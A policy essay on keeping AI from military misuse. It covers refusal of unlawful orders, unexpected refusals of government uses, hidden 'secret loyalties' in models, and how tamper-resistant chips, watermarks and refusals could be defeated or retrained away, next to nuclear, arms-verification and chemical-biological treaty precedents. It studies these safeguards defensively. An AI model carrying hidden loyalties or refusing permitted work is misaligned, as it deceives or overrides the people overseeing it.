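*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed AI chip with a second processor that can enforce a set of rules on it. A secure enclosure would protect both, and the device would disable itself if it detected tampering. The paper focuses mainly on agreements between countries, but a legislature could in principle require similar chips for its own armed forces.

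Whoever could change the rules that a chip enforces could remove its restrictions. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring all, or a supermajority, of a group of approvers to agree to each change, but this leaves the question of who appoints the approvers. A chip can also enforce only rules that it can check. It might confirm that a model is an approved version, but it could hardly determine whether a strike is lawful.

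A government that possesses the chips has time to attack the enclosure, and Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model might require compromising only one device. The government could also interfere during design. They mention speculation that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One remedy they propose is for parties who distrust each other to build overlapping components, so that one party's hidden weakness isn't enough to defeat the protection. They suggest this might raise the overhead from perhaps 5 percent to 10. Even then, a government with an ordinary copy of the weights could run it on ordinary chips unless a law against doing so was enforced.

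Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. Many American warheads have coded locks that prevent the people guarding them from using them without authorization. The locks show that technology can bind someone who physically holds a weapon, so long as someone else controls the codes. They don't bind the president, because they are meant to keep the weapons under the president's control.

### Models that refuse illegal orders

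Governments rely on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law. They worry that AI agents that governments use, if not designed this way, would be much more willing than human employees to follow unlawful orders, and they call such agents "AI henchmen".

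The proposal borrows from the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that agency law assumes agents must themselves obey the law and are accountable if they break it. An employer therefore can't escape the consequences of a crime by having an employee commit it. An AI agent would likewise refuse an illegal action even when the action served the person giving the orders.

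A government that demands "any lawful use" can hardly object in principle to a model that refuses unlawful uses. But such a model would not enforce Anthropic's exclusions. For example, if an agency may lawfully buy and analyze Americans' location records, the model would help it do so.

Someone also has to decide what the law requires. If the model defers to the government's lawyers, it will do whatever they approve, including acts a court later rules illegal. If it relies on its own reading, it may refuse a lawful order during a war. Training it to refuse only obvious crimes would avoid many of these disputes, but a government could then look for less obvious ways to break the law.

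Anyone able to retrain the model could remove its refusals. Refusals could therefore bind an officer who uses the model, but only law could keep a ministry that holds the weights from altering it. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them official power. Governments would need to repeat that check after every update. Supporters of law-following AI are fairly cautious about it, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call it a "plausibly desirable" form of technology in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

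### Outside audit

An auditor can't stop a government from misusing a model, but can report the misuse to a legislature, a court or the public. To do this, the auditor needs records of how people used the model, kept where those people can't delete them. The Pentagon can test models before deploying them, as Anthropic pointed out in its court filing, but that testing lets the customer check the vendor and can't serve as an audit of the customer.

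Some technical methods would help. Tse and colleagues describe ways to trace an altered copy to its original model, and watermarks that developers can put in the weights. A government that holds the weights can defeat both with some effort. Tse and colleagues also warn that reviewers' tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

An executive can overrule auditors by denying them clearances or refusing to hand over records. A legislature can respond by withholding money, if it is willing to. Whether the restrictions bind the government therefore depends almost entirely on law and politics. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office had enough access to survey officials from ten military AI projects, but asking officials about a project is much easier than testing whether its model still refuses the requests it should.

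### Who should set the limits

The America First Policy Institute objects to Anthropic's contract terms on the grounds that officials who answer to the public should make such decisions. The same objection applies equally to restrictions built into a model. A senior administration official raised a practical objection in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), calling it unworkable for Claude to block certain applications unexpectedly. A refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths, even if the developer meant well. The D.C. Circuit already counts trained-in restrictions as manipulation of the product, as National Law Review explains.

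Governments also have a security reason to distrust restrictions they can't inspect. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that a chief executive could give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. A ministry that accepts a vendor's restrictions may not know whether the vendor has disclosed them all. This seems a better argument for publishing and testing the restrictions than for having none. Forethought recommends that developers include rules against helping with coups in their model specifications and government contracts.

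The democratic objection is strong against limits that a company sets alone, but much weaker against limits set by elected legislators. A legislature could require military models to refuse certain orders, and make it a crime to remove those refusals without a court's permission. Courts could rule on disputed uses, and several agencies could share the keys. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that an executive order already requires AI systems in the US government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. So the executive branch has already accepted rules for how its models behave. The article suggests refining those requirements and putting them into statute, and names law-following AI as another possible requirement. A president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

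Legislatures are slow, as the unfinished American bills on military AI show. A statute can also fail if an executive ignores it and officials, officers and judges go along. An AGI could replace many of the officials whose refusal would have mattered.

Technical restrictions could make up for part of that loss. To misuse a model that refuses illegal orders, a ministry would have to find engineers to retrain it. If a court held part of the key, the ministry would also have to get around the court. A government with months to prepare and loyal engineers could probably manage both. But those engineers would know what they were removing and why, and one of them might refuse or tell a judge.

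## Whether having the capacity leads states to build the weapon

A government that could turn a civilian technology into a weapon doesn't always do so. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan had a large nuclear power industry and planned to extract plutonium from its spent fuel. This gave it the latent capacity to build a bomb, but it has never built one. Dozens of countries have had reactors for decades, so if capacity alone led states to build weapons, the history of nuclear power should show it.

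### From reactor to bomb

A power reactor produces plutonium as a by-product. A reprocessing plant can separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, and a government can then use it in new fuel or in a bomb. Enriching uranium is a second route to a bomb. Fuhrmann explains in his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, that reactors can run on uranium enriched to 2 or 3 percent, while a bomb needs about 90 percent, and that a country able to reach the lower level will not find the higher one much harder.

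Some smaller items also have both civilian and nuclear weapons uses. Hospitals break up kidney stones with a machine called a lithotripter, which needs a very precise electronic switch that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Iraq bought several lithotripters and asked for 120 extra switches as "spare parts". Germany approved the machines, but the extra switches never arrived.

### The evidence that civilian help leads to weapons

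Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 in which one country promised another peaceful nuclear technology, materials or know-how. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists.

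The proposed mechanism resembles drift. Foreign help leaves a country with trained scientists, equipment and a nuclear bureaucracy, and people who had not planned on a bomb start to see one as feasible. India, for example, used a research reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States in developing the nuclear device it tested in 1974.

Fuhrmann's dissertation tests the same argument and estimates the size of the effect. It uses a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor changes the rate at which countries without a weapons program start one. Each additional agreement raised that rate by 11 percent, or by 12 percent with a different list of starting dates. The 11 percent estimate is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Having a military rival raised the rate by 868 percent, and passing a threshold of industrial development raised it by 325 percent.

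An 11 percent increase in risk from one agreement is small, but countries sign many. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when Fuhrmann says its weapons program began. He calculates that the eight additional agreements raised its risk by 88 percent, adding 11 percent for each. In a Cox model the increases compound, so the figure should be about 130 percent.

Governments that already want a bomb might sign agreements to get help building it, so the causation could also run the other way. Fuhrmann estimated both directions together and still found that agreements made a weapons program more likely.

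### The evidence that power programs rarely do

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked whether countries with nuclear energy programs, meaning a power reactor in operation or under construction, go on to seek nuclear weapons. He counted 28 countries that had such a program between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued the weapons. Several of them, including Finland, Japan, and East and West Germany, were in dangerous regions.

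Only five countries had a nuclear energy program before they pursued the bomb, and of those, only Argentina already had a working power reactor. Scholars still debate whether Argentina ever meant to build a weapon.

Miller then compared the yearly chance of starting a weapons program from 1954 to 2000. It was 0.17 percent for countries with a working power reactor and 0.25 percent for the rest. The order reversed when he also counted reactors under construction, to 0.51 percent for countries with a reactor working or being built and 0.20 percent for those without. But countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, so he ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for such differences. He found no clear effect of nuclear power in any of them, and seven of the estimates were slightly negative. One of the two positive estimates implied 40 percent higher odds,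 while industrial capacity in the same model multiplied the odds by about seven.

These events are so rare that a rate of 0.17 percent over the 592 country-years with a working reactor comes to a single case. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. They are good evidence against a large effect but can't rule out a moderate one, such as his own 40 percent.

He accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks politics cancels much of this advantage in two ways. One is that a power program attracts attention. Among 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking the bomb, 14.8 percent of those about countries with energy programs were underestimates, compared with 51.5 percent of those about countries without them. The assessments of countries with energy programs weren't much more accurate overall, though, because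 almost half were overestimates. The declassified assessments also aren't a random sample.

The other is that a country with nuclear power stations has more to lose. Most reactors need fuel and parts from a few foreign suppliers, who can stop selling. Countries that sought the bomb while they had a nuclear energy program faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years, compared with 8.9 percent for countries that sought it without one. In 1977 most of the Taiwanese officials at a meeting on American demands said that Taiwan had to accept them. Nuclear power would soon supply half its electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel.

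Sweden is an interesting case for the argument about program purpose. It set up its energy program in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a nuclear weapon. The program came to rely on American heavy water and then on the prospect of American enriched uranium, both of which came with conditions against military use. Partly because of these conditions, Sweden gave up the idea of a bomb, and the program became civilian despite its founders' military aim.

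These restraints have failed too. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programs. Other countries avoided the restraints by not building power stations. Israel and North Korea built reactors in secret, and Iraq secretly acquired enrichment technology. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons program in Iraq, partly because it expected any such program to depend on a large foreign reactor.

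### Why the two studies disagree

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree mostly because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted civilian nuclear agreements, including ones for training and research reactors, while Miller counted power reactors. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Iraq, signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Fuhrmann therefore treats Iraq as a country that sought the bomb after getting civilian help, while Miller treats it as one that sought the bomb without an energy program.

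Miller deliberately left out research reactors and general know-how. He thought that showing a link between nuclear knowledge and nuclear weapons would be close to tautological, since nobody can build the weapons without the knowledge. That seems a little unfair to Fuhrmann, who claims that the knowledge also makes states *want* a weapon. The two findings are compatible if know-how makes governments more interested in a weapon and a power industry gives them a reason not to build one.

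A general AI system is more like Fuhrmann's know-how than a power station, because whoever has the weights has the ability. A country that rents an American model, or runs its own on American chips, is closer to Taiwan's position, since a supplier could cut it off. This would restrain buyers much more than it would restrain the United States, because no foreign supplier of models has that kind of leverage over it.

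Recent reports suggest that the restraints on nuclear weapons may be weakening. Miller noted that by 2017 the United States had lost much of its position in the nuclear market, and with it some of its leverage. CNAS (2026) calls efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons relatively successful but sees new reasons to doubt that this will last. The Belfer Center (2025) likewise thinks a world with more nuclear-armed states is possible again, and points to June 2025, when Israel and the United States used force over Iran's nuclear program. Some latent states have held back because others threatened them rather than by their own choice, and threats don't always work.

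### Institutions founded to be civilian

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a stricter rule than most civilian programs. Under its convention, it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025) quote this wording in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, where they argue at length for keeping such rules. They write as advocates, but their paper is useful on who adopted the rules and who is now trying to remove them.

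CERN's rule against military work is in a treaty, so a single government can't repeal it. National funding bodies also help enforce it. In Britain, for example, the agency that pays for work at CERN has to make sure its scientists respect the treaty. The rule has probably been easy to keep as well, because discoveries like the Higgs boson have little military use, and member states that want weapons research can do it elsewhere. France's atomic energy commission, for instance, has a separate directorate for military work. War has affected CERN mainly through its choice of partners. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN decided to let its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes lapse in 2024.

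The European Space Agency's convention limits the agency to "exclusively peaceful purposes". Governments can read "peaceful" as "non-aggressive", which allows surveillance satellites and secure military communications. In November 2025 the agency's member states agreed to fund European Resilience from Space, a program meant to serve both defense and civilian users, and they didn't have to amend the convention to do it. CERN's convention would have been harder to interpret this way, because it rules out work for military requirements whether or not anyone considers that work peaceful.

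German universities call their rules against military research *civil clauses*. The occupying powers imposed the first in 1946 on the Technical University of Berlin, which had worked on the V-2 rocket. Allied pressure led to a second in 1956 at the nuclear research center in Karlsruhe. Universities adopted most of the later ones themselves, sometimes after a student vote, and more than 70 institutions now have one. Military research continued elsewhere in Germany throughout, including at the Fraunhofer Society, which the defense ministry has funded since the mid-1950s.

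The pressure to loosen the clauses came from governments and their advisers. In March 2024 the federal research ministry proposed funding incentives for civilian and military researchers to work together. That year's report from the government's expert commission on research and innovation proposed ending the separation between civilian and military research altogether. Bavaria passed a law that pushes its universities to cooperate with the army and rules out civil clauses. At DESY, a large physics laboratory with a peaceful-research rule, the directors opened a discussion about allowing military work, and opponents started a petition. However, an academy of media arts in Cologne adopted a new clause in 2024.

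Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, loosened its restrictions in stages. From the 1990s it effectively barred civilian institutions from using government money for military research. In 2018 it allowed such research if it did not support offensive weapons, and it has since relaxed the rule further. Japan's main scientific council has maintained its opposition longer. It renounced research for war in 1950, repeated the pledge in 1967, and reaffirmed both statements in 2017. The defense ministry had begun to fund university projects two years earlier, and the council has no power to stop it from offering the money.

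In each case, governments changed the rules, or pressed institutions to change them, because they felt less secure and wanted more military research, not because the research itself had drifted into weapons. This is evidence against the idea that capability alone erodes a civilian purpose. It is not very reassuring, though, because a government that feels threatened is also most likely to want an AGI for its army. CERN's example is especially hard to copy, since a general AI system would be far more useful to an army than particle physics is.

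### Is there a separate step after AGI?

A country with a power reactor still has to produce bomb material, design a weapon and build it. That takes money and time, and other governments may notice and object. Most of the restraints Miller describes work by making this work riskier. For AGI, how much work remains depends on what the military wants to do.

| What the state already has | What it still has to do | What outsiders might see |
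|---|---|---|
| A power reactor, and it wants a bomb | Enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, then design and build the weapon | Plants, purchases and sometimes a test |
| An AGI, and it wants autonomous weapons | Collect sensor data, build or adapt the weapons, test and approve them | Factories and field trials, but not the software |
| An AGI, and it wants to attack a network | Choose a target, get access to it, give the order | Usually nothing until the attack, and perhaps not then |
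| An AGI, and it wants intelligence analysis | Connect the model to secret data | Almost nothing |

Autonomous weapons come closest to the nuclear case. Turning a general model into a fielded weapon is slow because it requires data, hardware and testing, and a country without a drone industry would have to build one or import the parts. Foreign suppliers could refuse to sell those parts, as they did with reactor fuel. But many armies already own drones and missiles that need an operator's approval before they strike. For these armies, the last step to autonomy may be a software update and a change in the rules, which would cost little and could not be seen by satellite.

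Even so, someone has to order the change and accept responsibility for what the weapons do, and governments sometimes decline to do so even when the change would take little work.

The gap between having the capacity and having the weapon is much smaller in cyber operations. In the 1960s the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor and, as Fuhrmann notes, with weapons-grade uranium to run it. A general model that can write working exploits for defenders is like a reactor that comes with bomb fuel, because it supplies the part that is hardest to get. Attackers still have to study their target and get into its network without being caught. This can take months against a well-defended target, but it doesn't require a special plant, and many governments already employ people to do it. Sanctions could punish an attack afterward but would do little to stop a state from preparing one,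 because the preparation is hard to see.

A state can have the ability to attack and choose not to, as with nuclear weapons. It may hold an exploit for years without using it to shut anything down. This restraint is a reason to expect less cyber warfare than states are capable of, but a state that holds back has still built the weapon.

A state that has a general model needs to build hardly anything more to use it for intelligence analysis. Its intelligence agencies already have intercepted messages, satellite images and analysts, so they can add the model to their existing work. Security approvals may delay this, as they delayed commercial models at the Pentagon, but the government doesn't have to decide to start a new kind of program.

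The nuclear statistics are a poor guide to whether states will use AGI to collect intelligence. Fuhrmann and Miller could study what leads a state to start a weapons program because most states never start one. Most governments already collect intelligence, so they would not have to abandon a policy of restraint to use AGI for it. A legislature could still limit which records an intelligence agency may give the model, or what its analysts may ask about the country's own citizens.

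## Whether rivals can tell a civilian program from a military one

A civilian charter reassures a rival government only if the rival can check that the program follows it. West Germany faced this problem in 1967, while helping to negotiate the inspection rules for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal commercial nuclear secrets. But they recognized that inspections would let Moscow see that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. They raised no concern about other military secrets, presumably because inspecting a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft.

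*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses cases like this one to explain why states manage to limit some military technologies and not others. The explanation depends on *distinguishability*, which is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and *integration*, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

### What outsiders can see

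How easily rivals can tell a civilian program from a military one depends on four factors. The first is the technology's physical properties, such as the heavy guns and armor that a battleship has and a cargo ship lacks. The second is its development pathway, since a state can more easily hide a weapons project behind a civilian one if both need the same equipment and methods. The third is doctrine and deployment, because armed forces often keep and operate their equipment in ways that civilians don't. The fourth is the speed of conversion, because others have more time to notice if a state needs longer to turn a civilian product into a weapon.

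How easily rivals can tell a civilian program from a military one can change. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, American satellites could already find the Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space program used the same boosters and sites as the missile force. The Americans therefore demanded inspections of both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the space program from the missile force, mostly because the rockets and launch sites had changed, not because the satellites had improved. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

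### Why inspections are risky

Integration matters because the more widely a country uses a technology, the more an inspector can learn that has nothing to do with the treaty. Suppose a treaty limits armed drones. An inspector at an air base might also learn the weak points of other drones and see whatever is parked beside them. At a civilian drone factory, she might learn trade secrets, how many drones the country could build in a war, and where an enemy should bomb to stop production.

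Even inspectors with sweeping powers can fail if a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to find out whether German factories were making arms, but many of the 7,000 factories had machines that could make either military or civilian goods. Rhein-Metall, for example, produced artillery under cover of railway work. Germany had to accept the inspectors because it had lost the war, but the United States and China could refuse them.

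### Missiles, reactors, warships and cyber weapons

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five count twice because they changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970 (2 cases, both with agreements) | Warships (16 cases, many with agreements) |
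| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear reactors and fuel plants (6 cases, 3 with agreements) | Cyber weapons (5 cases, 1 with an agreement) |

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspections, because spies could recognize a warship under construction. Nuclear plants did need inspections, but countries could tolerate them because the plants had so few other uses.

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone". The only agreement in that zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing inspection system. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that ordinary political disputes also helped prevent such a system.

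Space technology has been in the dead zone since about 1970. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the shuttle civilian and said they would not use it as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way to prove this. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about other American space systems.

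The results fit the theory well, but only five cases fall in the dead zone and two in the opposite corner, so classifying a few of them differently could change the pattern. Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves. They don't claim that technology alone decides whether states reach an agreement.

### Is AI in the dead zone?

AI isn't one of the 24 technologies, because the study leaves out those that only improve weapons or help to make them. Vaynman and Volpe classify a few of these separately, and find that semiconductors and high-performance computers are highly integrated and that their military uses are hard to distinguish from their civilian ones. No treaty limits either technology, but that is weak evidence about AI, since states had little reason to want such a treaty.

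The case for putting AI in the dead zone, which Vaynman and Volpe make in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues, therefore depends more on reasoning than on the data. They argue that inspectors checking what an AI system is for would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which would expose both military and commercial secrets.

A general model does badly on most of the four attributes. Its weights look the same whoever the customer is, civilian and military developers train it in much the same way, and new software can be installed quickly. Deployment is the most promising attribute, because a model on an isolated military network is at least in a different place from a public model. *The GPT Dilemma* similarly finds that military use becomes easier to recognize once someone connects a model to equipment.

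AI could also make other weapons harder to recognize. A crewless warship needs no cabins or life-support systems, so a navy could put missile launchers on a self-steering cargo ship that looked like an ordinary freighter. Vaynman and Volpe found that digital computing made military equipment harder to tell from civilian equipment, but that the internal combustion engine made military vehicles and ships easier to tell from civilian ones.

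### The cartel proposal

Vaynman and Volpe think inspectors can't police AI itself, so they want the leading states and companies to form a cartel that would make military AI recognizable. Military systems might have to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips, or explain their decisions in a way auditors could follow. Members would audit each other and supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules. Companies might join to keep their government customers. American chemical firms, for example, accepted an arms treaty partly because they could have lost $600 million a year by staying outside it.

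A watermark would identify the systems a government admits are military, but a government that wanted to cheat would leave it off. Auditors could catch this only by examining systems that governments claim are civilian, which would raise the same problem with secrets that put AI in the dead zone. The cartel would therefore probably work better between governments that want others to recognize their weapons, perhaps to deter an attack, than as proof that a program is civilian.

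Vaynman and Volpe say that for the cartel to work, any secret lead would also have to be short and give only a limited advantage, and members would have to be able to join without exposing important secrets. They expect the major powers to reach AGI at about the same time. If one country could instead gain a decisive lead, cheating would be too tempting, and the cartel would fail when rivals most needed reassurance.

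In their 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states can't verify limits on a technology, they should try to limit behavior instead. A ban on attacking power grids, for instance, would not require anyone to inspect a model. But other states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

### A project too big to hide

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the same framework and agrees that a treaty covering all AI is unlikely to succeed, but it is more optimistic about one covering only superintelligence. It argues that a project to build superintelligence would be distinguishable because it would need the very largest data centers, which satellites could see. The project would also not yet be integrated, because the economy would not depend on a superintelligence that didn't exist yet. The paper concedes that the project might not be distinguishable if developers learned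 to spread the training over many smaller sites or to use much less computing power.

A satellite can show how big a data center is, but not whether its purpose is civilian or military, and companies also build enormous data centers for commercial models. *The Manhattan Trap* doesn't need to solve this problem, because it proposes that governments agree not to build superintelligence at all. Satellites would be much less helpful to a country that wanted rivals to accept its civilian AGI project, because they would reveal the project but not its purpose.

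The claim that the project would not be integrated is also doubtful. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, AI developers usually release useful early versions of their technology while they build better ones. If a superintelligence project did the same, businesses and armies would come to rely on its earlier models, and inspectors could learn a lot about those users by examining the project. A government could keep the models secret, but it would give up years of economic and military benefits, and its secrecy would probably alarm rivals.

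*The Manhattan Trap* has a better argument that verification doesn't need to be perfect. It models the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In its example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table seems to reverse these last two numbers, but only this reading fits the description.) A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* points from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is the better choice if *p* is more than 1/9, so even quite poor verification might be enough.

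But the threshold depends on how much a government values winning the race. The paper gives the lone racer only 2 points, on the grounds that superintelligence would endanger even the country that built it. A government that expected to control the system might give that outcome 9 points, and would then need to be at least 50 percent confident in its rival. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that governments with the same evidence about each other could still disagree about how much verification they need.

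### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists methods that could at least show where a country keeps its AI chips and roughly what they are doing. Measurements of a data center's power use might show whether it is training a model or running a finished one. Cameras could help ensure that nobody removes the chips, and inspectors could check building plans for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

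These checks would be easier if governments kept AI data centers away from military bases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends this because inspectors on a base might learn sensitive information. *The Manhattan Trap* advises against training superintelligence alongside the computers that run military AI. Even with such separation, a government could later copy a finished model to a base.

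Special chips could let inspectors check a program more thoroughly while learning less about its secret work. Aarne and Petrie propose chips that can enforce rules about their own use and produce records that other countries can trust. A military data center could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only short, verifiable statements that it had complied with an agreement. A laboratory handling dangerous biological data could prove that it had not used the data to train a powerful model, without revealing what it was studying.

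Countries would first have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that international monitors stay at the factories and that testers examine about one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices through the factory, this sampling would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. Other safeguards would make detection more likely, but a few compromised chips might be enough to run a stolen model.

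The chips might greatly reduce the risk of exposing secrets, but they would help less in distinguishing civilian from military use. A chip might measure the size of a training run or detect certain kinds of biological data. But Aarne and Petrie admit that a chip could not easily detect whether it was controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone was "dropping packages or bombs". An army might also replace the chip in a drone once a war began. And a country could train models on ordinary chips in a secret data center, so other governments would still need their intelligence agencies.

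### What rivals believe

Even accurate verification may not reassure a government that has already made up its mind. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that a rival's beliefs about an AGI program matter more for peace than the program's progress. A government that expected to lose the race might attack the program with missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage or even assassinations. Even a truly civilian program could provoke such an attack, especially if any AGI could do military work, because its charter would then matter little.

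Uncertainty makes rivals' beliefs about each other harder to correct. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can reach different conclusions about which is ahead. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make them quick to act in a crisis.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage by rivals would deter states from aggressive bids for AI dominance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that such bids are hard to detect. If rivals can't reliably recognize such a bid, they might miss a military program or sabotage a civilian one.

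Mueller doubts that restraint would quickly win a rival's trust, because foreign governments notice whatever fits their existing suspicions and believe actions over words. The United States has already put commercial models on classified networks, so Chinese officials have good reason to doubt that American AI companies are purely civilian. American officials have the same reason to doubt the Chinese companies whose models the PLA has tried to buy. Mueller advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but he notes that the US government has little influence over companies that exaggerate it to attract investors.

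Suspicion doesn't always lead to an attack. China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy what they learn, and use it more effectively. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI that a private American company had built. In that case, private ownership might make the project look less threatening even if nobody could verify its purpose. The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic probably made private ownership less reassuring.

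## What the biological and chemical weapons conventions show

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened in 1993, ban weapons but keep the science behind them legal. Drug companies still grow dangerous bacteria, and factories still make poisonous chemicals in enormous amounts. Both treaties ban biological agents and chemicals according to their purpose, so they are the closest precedent for an agreement that would let people build a general AI system but forbid armies to use it in certain ways.

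### What the treaties ban

Under Article I of the biological convention, a state promises never to make, acquire or keep germs or toxins if their type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* points out that this ban isn't absolute, since a laboratory with a good medical reason can keep almost any germ. Article I also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

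The chemical convention works the same way. Article II counts all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Arms control specialists call this the *general purpose criterion*.

Waterworks use chlorine as a disinfectant, and manufacturers use it to make PVC pipes. German troops released it at Ypres in 1915, in the first large gas attack of the First World War. Chlorine isn't on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, but an army that drops a cylinder of it on a town has still used a chemical weapon under the treaty. A treaty that banned only a fixed list of substances would have had to either allow chlorine attacks or ban chlorine's civilian uses too.

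The rule about quantities gives outsiders something to check besides a government's word. A laboratory that tests vaccines may need a few grams of a pathogen, but it would struggle to explain a tonne. The rule helps little with chlorine, because the amount in a few bombs is tiny compared with a city's ordinary supply.

Some of the permitted purposes are military. Armies may make small amounts of nerve agent to test masks and antidotes. They may also use chemicals in ways that are "not dependent on the use of the toxic properties of chemicals". An air force can therefore use hydrazine, which is very poisonous, as rocket fuel. NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, an Indian government guide, explains that police may use tear gas but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

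Governments have disagreed about who decides what a piece of equipment is for. Switzerland joined the biological convention but reserved the right to judge for itself which equipment the ban covered. The United States objected that no state could decide this alone. It thought the ban covered items whose design showed they could be used only as weapons, and items intended for that use. The ICRC comments that few items would meet those criteria.

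### Inspectors for chemistry, but not for biology

The chemical convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. The schedules determine how closely inspectors watch a chemical, while the general purpose criterion determines what is illegal. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Plants that make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year must declare it, and those that make more than 200 tonnes are subject to inspection.

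A new member has 30 days to submit its first declarations to the OPCW. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, inspectors visited about 240 industrial sites a year, out of nearly 5,000 subject to inspection. At that rate an average plant would wait about twenty years for a visit, though inspectors went to the riskier ones more often. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, but no government did so in the convention's first 25 years.

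On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last chemical weapon in its declared stockpile, a rocket filled with sarin. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents its members had declared, but its inspectors could not verify the destruction of stocks that governments had kept secret.

The biological convention has 189 members, according to the UN disarmament office's guide *Biological Weapons Convention*. The chemical convention has 193. But the biological convention has no inspectors. Its members are supposed to report each year on matters such as their high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, and many don't. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the accused may have a veto there.

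In the 1990s BWC members tried to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations and inspections. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have required states to send declarations to a new organization, possibly within 60 days. The draft put "60", the organization and even the word "verification" in square brackets because members had not yet agreed on them. The United States rejected a later draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters but might expose commercial secrets and American work on biological defense. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, says that disputes over export controls also contributed. Verification is technically difficult because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

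The group worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks. Richard Guthrie's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that several delegates had wanted to continue without the United States.

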